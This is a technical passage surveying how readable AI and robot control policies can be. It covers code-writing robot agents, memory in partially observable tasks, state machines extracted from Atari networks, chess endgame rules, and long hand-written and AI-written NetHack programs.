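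Newer systems have overtaken these results. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, a system in which a general AI model directs the whole task. The model takes in camera images, writes a piece of code that moves the arm, checks the result and writes the next piece. AMP1 has no ready-made skills for grasping, pushing or placing, although it still uses a motion planner underneath. It solved all 700 episodes on the seven tasks from *CaP-X*. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of tasks with rearranged objects and changed instructions, it succeeded in 95.2% of episodes, compared with 18.2% for the system Fu and colleagues presented eight months earlier.

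Bagherieh and colleagues also compared AMP1 with two large networks trained on robot demonstrations, π₀.₅ and FLUX 3 Action. They used a real arm, 12 tasks and nine trials per task, and RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks:

| Controller | Successes in 108 real trials | Success on RoboLab-120 | Average time per real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 30 (27.8%) | 28.0% | 62 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 (45.4%) | 42.9% | 44 seconds |
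| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 104 (96.3%) | 82.8% | 280 seconds |

AMP1, using Gemini 4 Argon as its model, reached 85.6% on RoboLab-120, against 51.0% for the best learned policy on the public leaderboard. The comparison on the real arm slightly favours AMP1, because it could restart the arm after a collision, while the other two had their trials ended if a collision stopped the arm. Without restarts, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials, still far ahead of the others. Its main weakness is speed, since the arm spends about three quarters of the time waiting for the model, which rules out tasks such as catching a falling cup.

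Some of AMP1's solutions use contact as the soft hand does. When a piece of fruit was too wide for the gripper, the system pinned it against a heavier object so that it couldn't roll away, slid the gripper underneath and lifted it. When a book lay flat on the table, the system pushed it partly over the edge so that the gripper could hold the overhanging part.

Contact remains a common cause of failure when models get less help. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) withheld depth cameras, object-finding networks and grasping skills, but supplied motion planning and low-level control. The systems' success rates across 25 simulated tasks ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, with GPT-6 Astra doing best. Weaker systems mostly failed before there was evidence that the gripper had reached the right place. For the three best systems, more than half of the failures came later, when the robot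 failed to grasp an object, lost it or did not place it correctly.

AMP1 is not a transparent controller, even though every command it sends appears in readable code. The model writes the code for each step only after it receives the result of the last one, and nobody can read the model to find out what it will write. Bagherieh and colleagues came closer to a readable policy when they let the system practise and keep notes and code in a folder. On 42 two-armed tasks, practice raised its success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%. One task was to stand a mahjong tile up. By comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, the system inferred that the tile must be the right way up and recorded which end was the top. After one more round of practice, its success rate on new layouts of that task had risen from 10% to 100%.

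A person can read and correct such a folder, but the folder is only part of the controller. When Bagherieh and colleagues gave the folders written by Opus 5.5 to a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Haiku succeeded in 42.7% of episodes. That was about twice its success rate with notes from its own practice, and about half of Opus's rate with the same folders.

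## When does a task need long memory, and can that memory be read?

A task needs memory when something the agent saw earlier still affects the best action and the current observation doesn't reveal it. The amount of memory depends on the number of such facts, not on how long the agent has to keep them. A robot that learns in the morning which of two doors to use in the evening has to store only one bit all day. People can read even a long memory if it is made of separate facts with known meanings, such as the notes in AMP1's folder, but a much smaller memory can be unreadable if nobody knows what its contents stand for.

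### Beliefs and memory states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent's observations may not reveal the whole state. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has done and seen. With ten actions and ten observations, there are 10⁴⁰ possible records of 20 steps, too many to list in a table.

The agent can replace the record with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states that are consistent with what it has seen. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, give the standard rule for updating it. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes y, its new belief in state s′ is proportional to

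O(y | s′) × Σₛ b(s) T(s, a, s′).

The sum is the predicted probability that the action leads to s′, and O(y | s′) is the probability of observing y in state s′. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the belief state.

Suppose a robot has to find a charging station behind one of two doors, and its sensor indicates the correct door three times out of four. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each door. After one reading of "left", its belief in the left door is 0.75, and after a second it is 0.9. A reading of "right" then takes it back to 0.75. The belief depends only on how many more "left" readings than "right" readings there have been. Twenty readings can form over a million different sequences, but this difference can take only 21 values.

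If the robot opens a door as soon as it is 90% sure, it never needs to remember a difference larger than two, so its memory has five possible settings, from "two more for right" to "two more for left". A policy like this is a finite-state controller. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) defines such a controller as a map from an observation and a memory state to an action and a next memory state. It also mentions a well-known test maze for which one bit of memory (two memory states) is enough for optimal play.

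A good small controller can still be hard to find. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always find a memoryless policy whose reward is within a fixed fraction of the best memoryless policy's.

### Cancelling a disturbance

For one family of control tasks, theory gives the exact amount of memory a controller needs. Suppose a pump should deliver a steady flow, but a fault adds an unknown constant d to the flow. The controller applies a correction u and measures only the resulting error, e = u + d.

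A memoryless controller could set the next correction to −0.5e, but if d is 3, the error settles at 2. No memoryless rule can hold the error at zero for every fault, because the measurement at zero error is the same whatever d is, while the pump still needs a correction of −d. The controller therefore has to store a number. If it remembers its last correction and subtracts the latest error from it, the correction goes from 0 to −3 after one measurement and stays there.

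Now suppose the fault is a sine wave that repeats every six steps, with unknown height and timing. Each value equals the previous value minus the one before that, as in 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. The controller must store two numbers to continue the pattern, because the height and timing are both unknown. Each additional frequency requires two more stored numbers.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result, the internal model principle, in the 1970s. In linear systems, a controller that removes the error completely, even after small changes in the machine, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The counts of one and two are exact minimums for linear controllers, but a nonlinear controller could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. A controller may also need less memory if the engineer accepts a small remaining error or installs a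 sensor that measures the fault directly.

These memories are easy to read. In the constant case, the stored number is the fault with its sign reversed. In the other case, the update rule shows the frequency the controller is designed to handle.

### Games that need no memory

Memory can be necessary even when the agent sees the whole state, depending on what counts as success. Gimbert and Zielonka (2005), in *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, study two players who move a token around a finite graph forever. Each move has a label, such as a number of points, and the players have opposite preferences over the infinite sequences of labels. Gimbert and Zielonka prove that both players have optimal memoryless strategies on every finite graph if and only if both preferences meet two conditions:

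- **Monotone:** if one future is better than another after some history, it is never worse after a different history.
- **Selective:** switching between several ways of continuing never beats the best result of sticking to one of them.

A score based on the highest average a player ever reaches is not monotone. Suppose a player can either take 2 points once and then 0 forever, or take 1 point forever. After four moves worth 0, the first option reaches an average of at most 2/5, while the second approaches 1. After four moves worth 1, the first option reaches 6/5, while the second stays at 1. The better option depends on the earlier moves, so the player has to remember what they were worth.

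The selective condition fails when a robot must keep visiting both an office and a mailroom from the same junction. A memoryless robot always turns the same way, so it never reaches one of the rooms. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, solves an equivalent example with one bit of memory, which records the place the agent visited last.

Discounted reward, the objective in most reinforcement learning, satisfies both conditions. Gimbert and Zielonka also show how to avoid checking the conditions directly. If memoryless strategies are enough whenever one player makes all the moves, whichever player that is, they are also enough for two players. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) is about which preferences allow optimal play with finite memory instead. Randour reports that the inference from one player to two fails for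 finite memory in general, although it holds for one class of strategies. Combining several objectives can require huge or even infinite memory.

A memoryless strategy is not necessarily short. It can still be a table with a different move for each of a billion positions.

### When old observations stop mattering

Under partial observation, an agent can sometimes discard old information because new observations replace it. Golowich and colleagues identify a condition under which this happens, called observability. A POMDP is observable with constant c (0 < c ≤ 1) if any two beliefs at distance D imply observation distributions at least c × D apart, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities.

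The door sensor satisfies this with c = 1/2. For example, the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.8 apart. The first predicts a reading of "left" with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.5, so the predictions are 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 apart.

Suppose an agent forgets everything from more than t steps ago and restarts from complete ignorance at that point. Golowich and colleagues prove that in an observable POMDP, the average gap between its belief and that of an agent with the full record shrinks exponentially as t grows. A policy that uses only the last t actions and observations can therefore be nearly optimal. The required t grows in proportion to log(SH/ε)/c⁴, where S is the number of states, H the number of steps and ε the acceptable loss, so doubling the length of the task adds only a fixed amount to t.

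The resulting policies are short compared with a table of all records, but still too long to read. With ten actions and ten observations, a table of five-step windows has ten billion rows. The proof also gives no practical window length, because at c = 1/2 it guarantees only that the disagreement between the two beliefs, as measured in the proof, shrinks by one part in 2⁴⁴ per step.

The condition excludes many tasks that need memory. If a guard tells a robot a door code once and nothing repeats it, two different beliefs about the code predict the same observations, so c is 0. The robot's policy has to carry the code until the robot reaches the door, however long that takes. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states.

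### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Golowich and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds these short-window policies. It runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They argue that no algorithm could be much faster, but their argument assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, with a computer-checked proof.

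The short-window policies and the algorithm that finds them do not depend on the hypothesis, so that half of the result still holds. The other half no longer has a proof, and neither does the companion result that planning stays hard if the condition requires only that any two individual states look different, rather than any two beliefs.

These claims could still be true without the proof, as the blog Computational Complexity points out for all results that assumed the hypothesis. For a fixed c, the construction behind the main claim still turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a POMDP whose size is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times √n. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in about that time. OpenAI's algorithm is much slower, since its exponent is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), so a fast planner for observable POMDPs would require another large advance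 on 3-SAT.

Nothing has become easier in practice yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer.

The refutation also does not affect the negative results for POMDPs in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that some POMDPs have no optimal policy of polynomial size, unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Golowich and colleagues extend this to near-optimal policies and quasipolynomial size, under a similar assumption about a larger hierarchy.

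### Two environments that look the same

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that an agent must store some facts in memory, whatever form the memory takes. They consider an agent that could be in either of two environments and isn't told which. At some point it reaches a state that looks the same in both but requires different actions. If the agent is nearly optimal in both environments, its memory at that state must differ between the two.

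The theorem measures this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance between the two distributions of memory contents is at least

1 − ε/(ργᵗΔ) − ε/(ργᵘΔ).

Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible total reward, and ρ is the minimum probability that it reaches the shared state. The value gap Δ is the minimum loss from choosing a wrong action in that state. The agent reaches the shared state after t steps in one environment and u steps in the other.

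Suppose the agent always reaches the state after one step, so ρ = 1 and t = u = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value gap of 1 and an error of 0.09, each fraction is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, and the distance is at least 0.8.

The proof follows the same steps as this example. A wrong action reduces discounted reward by at least 0.9, and the agent loses at most 0.09 overall, so it chooses wrongly at most 10% of the time in each environment. It therefore takes the first environment's correct action with probability at least 0.9 there and at most 0.1 in the second environment, where that action is wrong. The state and goal are the same in both cases, so only the agent's memory can account for this difference of at least 0.8. If the two environments were equally likely, an observer who knew the memory's distribution in each could identify the environment from the memory at least 90% of the time.

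The guarantee weakens for later decisions because discounting reduces the loss from a late mistake. With the same numbers, the guarantee disappears if the agent needs 17 steps to reach the state.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that tried to tell from the network's internal values whether the controls were swapped. The table gives averages over eight training runs:

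| Agent | Reached the goal | Classifier accuracy after the first visit to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, given positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, given positions and actions | 78% | 100% |
| No memory, but told the setting | 100% | – |

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent that had not been told the setting, because nothing in the corridor reveals it. Agents with memory had to try an arm to learn the setting. Their remaining failures are probably due to training, since a recurrent network that was told the setting also succeeded only 78% of the time. Training also failed for the memoryless network, which did worse than the 50% it could have reached by always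 pressing the same button.

The classifier could read the memory because the researchers already knew what information to look for. The theorem guarantees that the memory contains that information, but not that a person could find it by inspection. Yamin and colleagues also show that a memory good enough to estimate the value of certain simple goals contains an approximate model of the environment's dynamics.

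### State machines from Atari players

An alternative is to convert the whole memory into a diagram. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for networks that play Atari games. They trained small additional networks to compress the player's memory and its summary of the screen into codes made of −1, 0 and 1. They then ran the player with these networks inserted and recorded which codes occurred and which followed which. Each distinct memory code became one state of a finite-state machine. A standard algorithm then merged states where this did not change the machine's behaviour.

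On small artificial tasks with a known smallest controller, this procedure recovered exactly that controller in 11 of 12 runs. In the Atari table, the ranges cover four runs with different code lengths:

| Game | States before merging | States after merging | Different screen codes after merging | Machine's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
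| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,820 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 | 773 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 | 100 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Some of these machines reveal a simple strategy. The Freeway player ignores the screen and always moves up. The Bowling player also ignores the screen, performing an opening sequence and then repeating a loop. In the three-state Pong machine, each screen code leads to the same state regardless of the previous one, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy uses no memory. The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and the screen, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what their states mean. A neural network still produces the screen codes in every case.

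*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that merging states had made the machines harder to understand. The algorithm combines states whenever doing so leaves the behaviour unchanged, even if the states belong to different situations. In one Pong machine, four clearly different moments of play led into the same state.

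They therefore started from the large machines and collapsed only the stretches in which each state has a single successor. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen. They then removed the branches at each decision point one by one, keeping each cut that maintained the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, no decision points were left, so a fixed sequence of actions could replace every player. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820.

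In Pong, one machine's only decision point depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. A map of the important pixels highlighted the ball and the paddles, which would suggest that the player was following the ball. Removing the decision point had no effect on the score.

These fixed sequences work because the researchers used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always produce the same result. The screen therefore adds no information beyond the elapsed time. The Pong policy can look memoryless in one analysis and blind in the other because either the screen or the elapsed time is enough to determine the next move. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes produced largely separate sets of states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyse.

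The size of an extracted machine also doesn't measure how much memory the task needs. The Cart-pole machines shrank to four states with two decision points, and they push left or right mainly according to the pole's velocity. Two LunarLander machines kept 184 and 230 decision points, but LunarLander's observations include the craft's position, speed and angle, and Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree solved a version of the task without any memory. The LunarLander machines have so many decision points because of how the network and the conversion divided up the task.

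### Ten facts or 1,024 states

Suppose a hotel robot has ten rooms on its list, and each guest can request or cancel cleaning at any time. Because the robot receives each message only once, it has to remember ten independent yes-or-no facts, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each combination requires different behaviour later, so no algorithm can merge any two of these states.

| | 1,024 unnamed states | Ten named bits |
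|---|---|---|
| A guest cancels cleaning in room 3 | 512 arrows to other states, 512 back to the same state | `clean[3] = False` |
| All 20 possible messages | 20,480 arrows | `clean[room] = requested` |
| Adding an eleventh room | 1,024 more states | One more bit |
| Finding out what the robot remembers | Look up the state in a key with 1,024 rows | Read the list |

Both controllers store the same information and behave identically. Randour also notes that the usual measure of a strategy's complexity, the number of states in its machine, partly reflects the choice of representation and can be far from what people mean by simple. Koul and colleagues' method turns each combination of code values into a single unnamed state, so it would turn the robot's ten bits into 1,024 states even if the network had stored them separately.

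Named bits work this well only when the robot knows each fact for certain or its uncertainties are independent. If they are independent, its belief state is ten probabilities. But suppose the robot learns that the answers for rooms 3 and 4 match, without learning what they are. The probability for each room is still 0.5, and a list of separate probabilities cannot record the match. In the worst case, a belief about ten facts takes 1,023 numbers. The rule that uses the memory needs structure too. "Clean the room if its bit is set" is short, but a rule that assigned an unrelated action to every combination of bits would need 1,024 rows, even if every bit were named.

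Whether a person can read a memory therefore depends more on its structure than on its length. A thousand rooms would need a thousand bits, and a person could still check any one of them and understand the rule that uses it. If the same memory were represented as unnamed states, the diagram would need about 10³⁰¹ of them. Length limits only how much a person can take in at once, which becomes a serious problem when the best action depends on many of the remembered facts together.

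## What if a task needs lookahead or thousands of special cases?

A short program can handle a task that needs lookahead, such as a chess ending, but a person usually can't predict its actions without repeating its calculations. A task with thousands of unrelated special cases, such as the computer game NetHack, needs a long program, which nobody can keep in mind even if every line is clear.

### When lookahead shrinks to a count

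In some chess endgames, a player can count squares instead of searching through sequences of moves. Suppose White has a king and a pawn, Black has only a king, and it is Black's turn. White wants to get the pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. A pawn on a4 needs four moves to reach a8. If White's king is too far away to matter, Black's king catches the pawn if it starts at most five moves from a8, because Black moves first. A king on f4 is five moves away and captures the new queen at once, but a king on g4 is six moves away and arrives too late.

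Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, extended this kind of rule to the whole ending. A chess expert divided the problem into parts and helped choose the patterns to test, and a program built a decision tree for each part from classified positions. A search to determine whether the pawn can run to the end takes up to nine half-moves of lookahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and up to 30,000 positions, while Shapiro's tree for this question needs at most eight tests. The full solution's six trees contain 39 tests in total and correctly classify all 83,622 legal positions with Black to move as won or drawn.

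Some of these tests contain a small computation, such as finding the black king's shortest path around the squares that the white king attacks. Two tests in the first tree handle only rare exceptions, such as stalemate, where a player has no legal move and the game is drawn. Without them, the tree is still right in 99.998% of cases.

A player who knows only which positions are won could move the king back and forth forever without winning, so this knowledge is not quite a policy. But this ending also has a short policy. Shapiro describes a 1977 program by Max Bramer that chose White's best move in every position with about 20 rules. Don Beal's program from the same year used 48 rules to separate wins from draws. It was correct, fast and compact, but people who inspected the rules could not understand them.

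### Rules that experts could not state

Shapiro's second ending gives Black a rook as well. White's pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and it is White's turn. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this case, and the masters he asked thought nobody could write complete rules for it. But experts could supply instructive positions, so Shapiro's program generalised from those.

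| Example positions supplied | Errors in 209,718 positions |
|---|---|
| 101 | 1,918 |
| 181 | 227 |
| 261 | 69 |
| 364 | 15 |

The first row took four person-weeks and was already 99.1% correct. The next three rows took another six weeks. Shapiro then checked the trees against a complete table of the ending and corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours.

The result was nine trees built on 36 patterns. They could print the reasons for a verdict, for example that White has no forced win because Black's king controls a key square, which lets Black delay the new queen. Danny Kopec, a chess master who had supplied many of the examples, preferred the shortest version, which left out every test that had not affected the verdict.

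The expert's division into parts mattered more than the number of examples. The final trees needed only 61 examples. A single, undivided tree built from the same 61 was right for 72% of positions on average, while always answering "won" would be right for 62%. With about 175 examples, a single tree could classify every position correctly, but Shapiro found such trees incomprehensible. The rules were also narrow. When a student used the same method for a pawn on b7, one file to the right, the solution was 94.8% correct.

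### Perfect play without a summary

A computer can solve a small ending by working backwards. It marks the positions that White has already won, then every position where White can move to a marked one, then every position where all of Black's moves lead to a marked one. It repeats the last two steps until there are no new positions to mark, and the finished table gives perfect play.

In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) looked for rules behind two much larger tables. They used the term "ultra-complex domains" for problems in which experts have no effective concepts and cannot construct any.

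| Ending | Positions | Rules found |
|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 83,622 | 39 tests, no errors |
| King and a7 pawn against king and rook | 209,718 | Nine trees, no errors |
| King and two bishops against king and knight | 121 million | No complete set |
| King and queen against king and two bishops | 121 million | No complete set |

The first two counts cover legal positions with one side to move, and the last two include illegal positions. Chess books had misjudged both of the larger endings until the tables corrected them. John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, used the table to study the ending with two bishops and a knight, but later tests showed that he had only partly mastered it.

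Michie and Hayes-Michie sent 13 grandmasters a perfectly played 71-move win in the ending with a queen and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. This is weak evidence that the ending has no summary, because the grandmasters saw only one line of play and may have had other reasons not to answer.

Michie and Hayes-Michie also wanted a program that could invent the necessary concepts itself. They began with recognising illegal positions with a king and rook against a king, a far easier task than explaining a 71-move win. From two examples in which the kings stood on neighbouring rows, their program proposed a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which a person then named "adjacent".

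Partial summaries are still possible. In the 1990s, the grandmaster John Nunn used such tables to write three books about more than twenty endings. A player can win most games with good general advice, even if the advice fails in some positions.

The tables also have a short exact description, consisting of the rules of chess and the backward procedure that generates the tables. Nobody has found a short description of the larger endings that is quick enough for a person to use.

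### What the reader of a search program can predict

A basic chess program is also short. It tries every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, gives each final position a score, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well. The score can be as simple as counting pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns.

A program that chose chess moves by that score alone, looking only at the result of its own move, would play terribly. It would take a defended pawn with its queen, because it would then be one pawn ahead. Searching one half-move further would show that the opponent can take the queen. A list of rules would need an exception for every arrangement of pieces in which a capture is bad, while the search finds these exceptions as they arise. In Tetris, one placement is often at least as good as another on every feature, so a player can discard the worse one without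 lookahead. A chess player can't safely discard moves this way, because giving up a queen can be the best move.

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so a search four half-moves deep covers 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A person who examined one per second would need more than nine days to choose one move. Programs avoid much of this work by skipping sequences that cannot change the result, but far too much remains to do by hand.

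The reader can still predict some things without running the program:

- **Guarantees:** if the program searches every sequence of four half-moves, it will find any checkmate that it can force within them.
- **Blind spots:** it will miss a danger that appears only on the fifth half-move, unless the scoring formula detects it.
- **Preferences:** if it only counts pieces, it will ignore a badly placed king until the search shows that this costs a piece or the game.

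In the king-and-pawn ending, some wins take 38 half-moves, so a program that looks four half-moves ahead and counts pieces may give the same score to a winning move and one that throws the win away. Adding Shapiro's trees to the scoring formula would let the program distinguish the two after a single move. A reader could then predict that the program would never give up a won position, but not which of several winning moves it would choose.

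### Learning concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, combines search with a neural network. Its search procedure is short, but nobody can read the network that guides it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and looked for ones that people might not know. They illustrated each concept with example positions instead of writing it as a rule.

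They then tested the concepts on four top grandmasters, all of whom got better at solving the example positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack but can learn. This suggests that people can come to understand parts of an unreadable policy.

Four grandmasters are a small sample, and these positions were chosen to show the concepts clearly. In an ordinary game, a player also has to notice when a concept applies and decide what to do when two concepts conflict. Improvement on selected positions doesn't show that the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves in general, and a set of concepts doesn't fully describe the policy.

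### The facts of NetHack

To win NetHack, which players call ascending, the player must find an amulet in a dungeon of about 50 levels and escape with it. Each game generates a new dungeon, and death is permanent. There are hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and many facts about them do not follow from any general principle. For example, a character can scare off some monsters by writing "Elbereth" on the floor, and can turn a long sword into Excalibur by dipping it in a fountain.

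A simple count shows why unrelated facts make a policy long. Suppose 300 kinds of food are each either safe or poisonous, with no pattern. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, each 300 bits long, but fewer than 2²⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 290 bits. So fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Unlike the proofs about small circuits, this argument needs no unproved assumption. Real games have some patterns, and a policy can leave out facts that rarely matter, so the argument does not give a minimum length for a NetHack program.

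*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places in a 2021 NetHack competition that also included neural networks. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Even that entry used hand-written rules to choose between skills and a network only for the fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) later trained better networks on AutoAscend's play, but found that making the networks larger was not enough to match AutoAscend's scores.

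The hand-written programs had an advantage because their programmers could build in what they knew about the game, but no entry came close to winning. Hambro and colleagues put the average score of a winning human game at 6.98 million. An earlier program, BotHack, had won, but according to *LuckyMera* (2023) it relied mostly on a loophole that the game no longer has.

### Clear lines in a long program

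Hambro and colleagues note that the hand-written entries often ran to many thousands of lines. Individual parts are still easy to read. AutoAscend's eating strategy has three rules:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat rations from the bag.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

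To apply the word "safe" in the first rule, a reader has to know a fact about every monster the character might eat. To predict that the character will eat, the reader also has to check that nothing more urgent applies, because AutoAscend chooses among strategies by priority and one can interrupt another. For example, seeing a monster interrupts exploration and starts combat, and a serious injury interrupts combat and starts healing. Combat has its own formula, which scores 34 possible actions.

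Sensible rules can also combine badly. Many entries kept weak characters on the upper levels, away from dangerous monsters. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) reports that AutoAscend stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8. Hambro and colleagues think staying near the top contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that does not explore soon runs out of food. A reader who checked the eating rules and the safety rules separately could approve both and miss this problem.

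### Long programs written by AI

Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could determine, this was the first win by a language-model agent. The software company Antithesis later published its own account of winning the game, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026).

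GPT-6 Astra could consult the game's source code, and it wrote the software it used to play, including helper programs for tedious tasks. Kenny did not read the code the model wrote, and reading it would not have been enough to predict the moves, because the model was still making decisions during play. The win came with a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, so it doesn't show that the model can win reliably.

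On a standard test, agents still make much less progress. The test scores an agent by the chance that a human player who had got equally far would go on to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20.6% as the best published score for a single game, also by GPT-6 Astra. That agent had no tools and received only its last 16 observations. Fox and colleagues gave the older GPT-5.6 a complete, searchable log of its play, and it scored 25.7% in its best first game. When it attempted the same dungeon five times and kept the log between attempts, its best score was 40.8%.

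Other experiments produced programs that play without a language model. For *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents a description of a game, a way to play it and an empty file. The agents wrote and tested programs on their own, and the finished programs then played new games with no model involved. One game was an unpublished dungeon game similar in type to NetHack. The table compares programs by GPT-6 Astra with those by Claude Fable 5, an earlier model from Anthropic:

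| Game and difficulty | Wins, Claude Fable 5 | Wins, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished dungeon game | 84.8% | 97.9% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" opponent | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest opponent, which cheats | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent | 4.7% | 100% |

The agents had to play the games to discover many of the special cases. In the dungeon game, programs written in one attempt, without play, won at most 27% of games on average, even with the best model. In a Civilization session, five new groups of settlers vanished one after another. The agent assumed that enemies had killed them and added escorts, which did not help. The game's log then showed that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food, so the agent made the program check for a food surplus before building more. The new rule is short and clear, and it worked in a replay, but the finished program still won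 only 2 of 16 games.

Huang and Xiao also replayed more than 4,000 intermediate versions of the programs for the dungeon game. Late in a session, when a new version won a game that the previous one had lost, an even earlier version had almost always won it already. This suggests that repairs for one situation often caused failures in another.

### Deep policies and long policies

A chess search program is a deep policy because its code is short but each action depends on a large calculation. AutoAscend is mostly a long policy. A person can trace a typical decision through a limited number of rules, but cannot remember all the rules that might apply next time. Many programs are both deep and long. AutoAscend, for example, includes a solver for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

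Dividing the work among people helps more with a long program than with a deep policy. Ten people could each check a tenth of a long program's facts. They would still have to study how the parts interact, but they would only need to confirm once that a monster is safe to eat. If the same ten people divided the 810,000 sequences behind one chess move, each would have 81,000 to examine, and most of that work would be useless for a different position. A deep policy calls instead for a concept, such as the count of squares in the pawn ending, that gives the result of a calculation without repeating it.

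## Does generality force an agent to be complex?

An agent that can pursue many goals must carry information about how its environment works. Several theorems prove this under different assumptions, but none of them shows that the information has to be large, that it sits in one part of the agent, or that nobody could read it. The stronger claim, that a general agent has to be opaque, usually rests on an argument like this:

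1. The world is complex.
2. An agent that does well at many tasks in the world must be able to predict it.
3. Anything that can predict a complex world is itself complex.
4. A person cannot read anything that complex.

### A sequence that defeats any predictor

The best support for the idea that good predictors must be complex is a theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor here is a program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

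For any predictor, three lines of Python produce a sequence on which it always fails:

```
bits = []
while True:
    bits.append(1 - predict(bits))
```

Each new bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that repeats the bit before last would learn that sequence, but it gets every bit of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 wrong.

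The program that prints the defeating sequence is the predictor plus these three lines, so the sequence is at most a small constant c more complex than the predictor. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Its defeating sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor must be longer than n − c bits. Random guessing doesn't help, because the program can always choose the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

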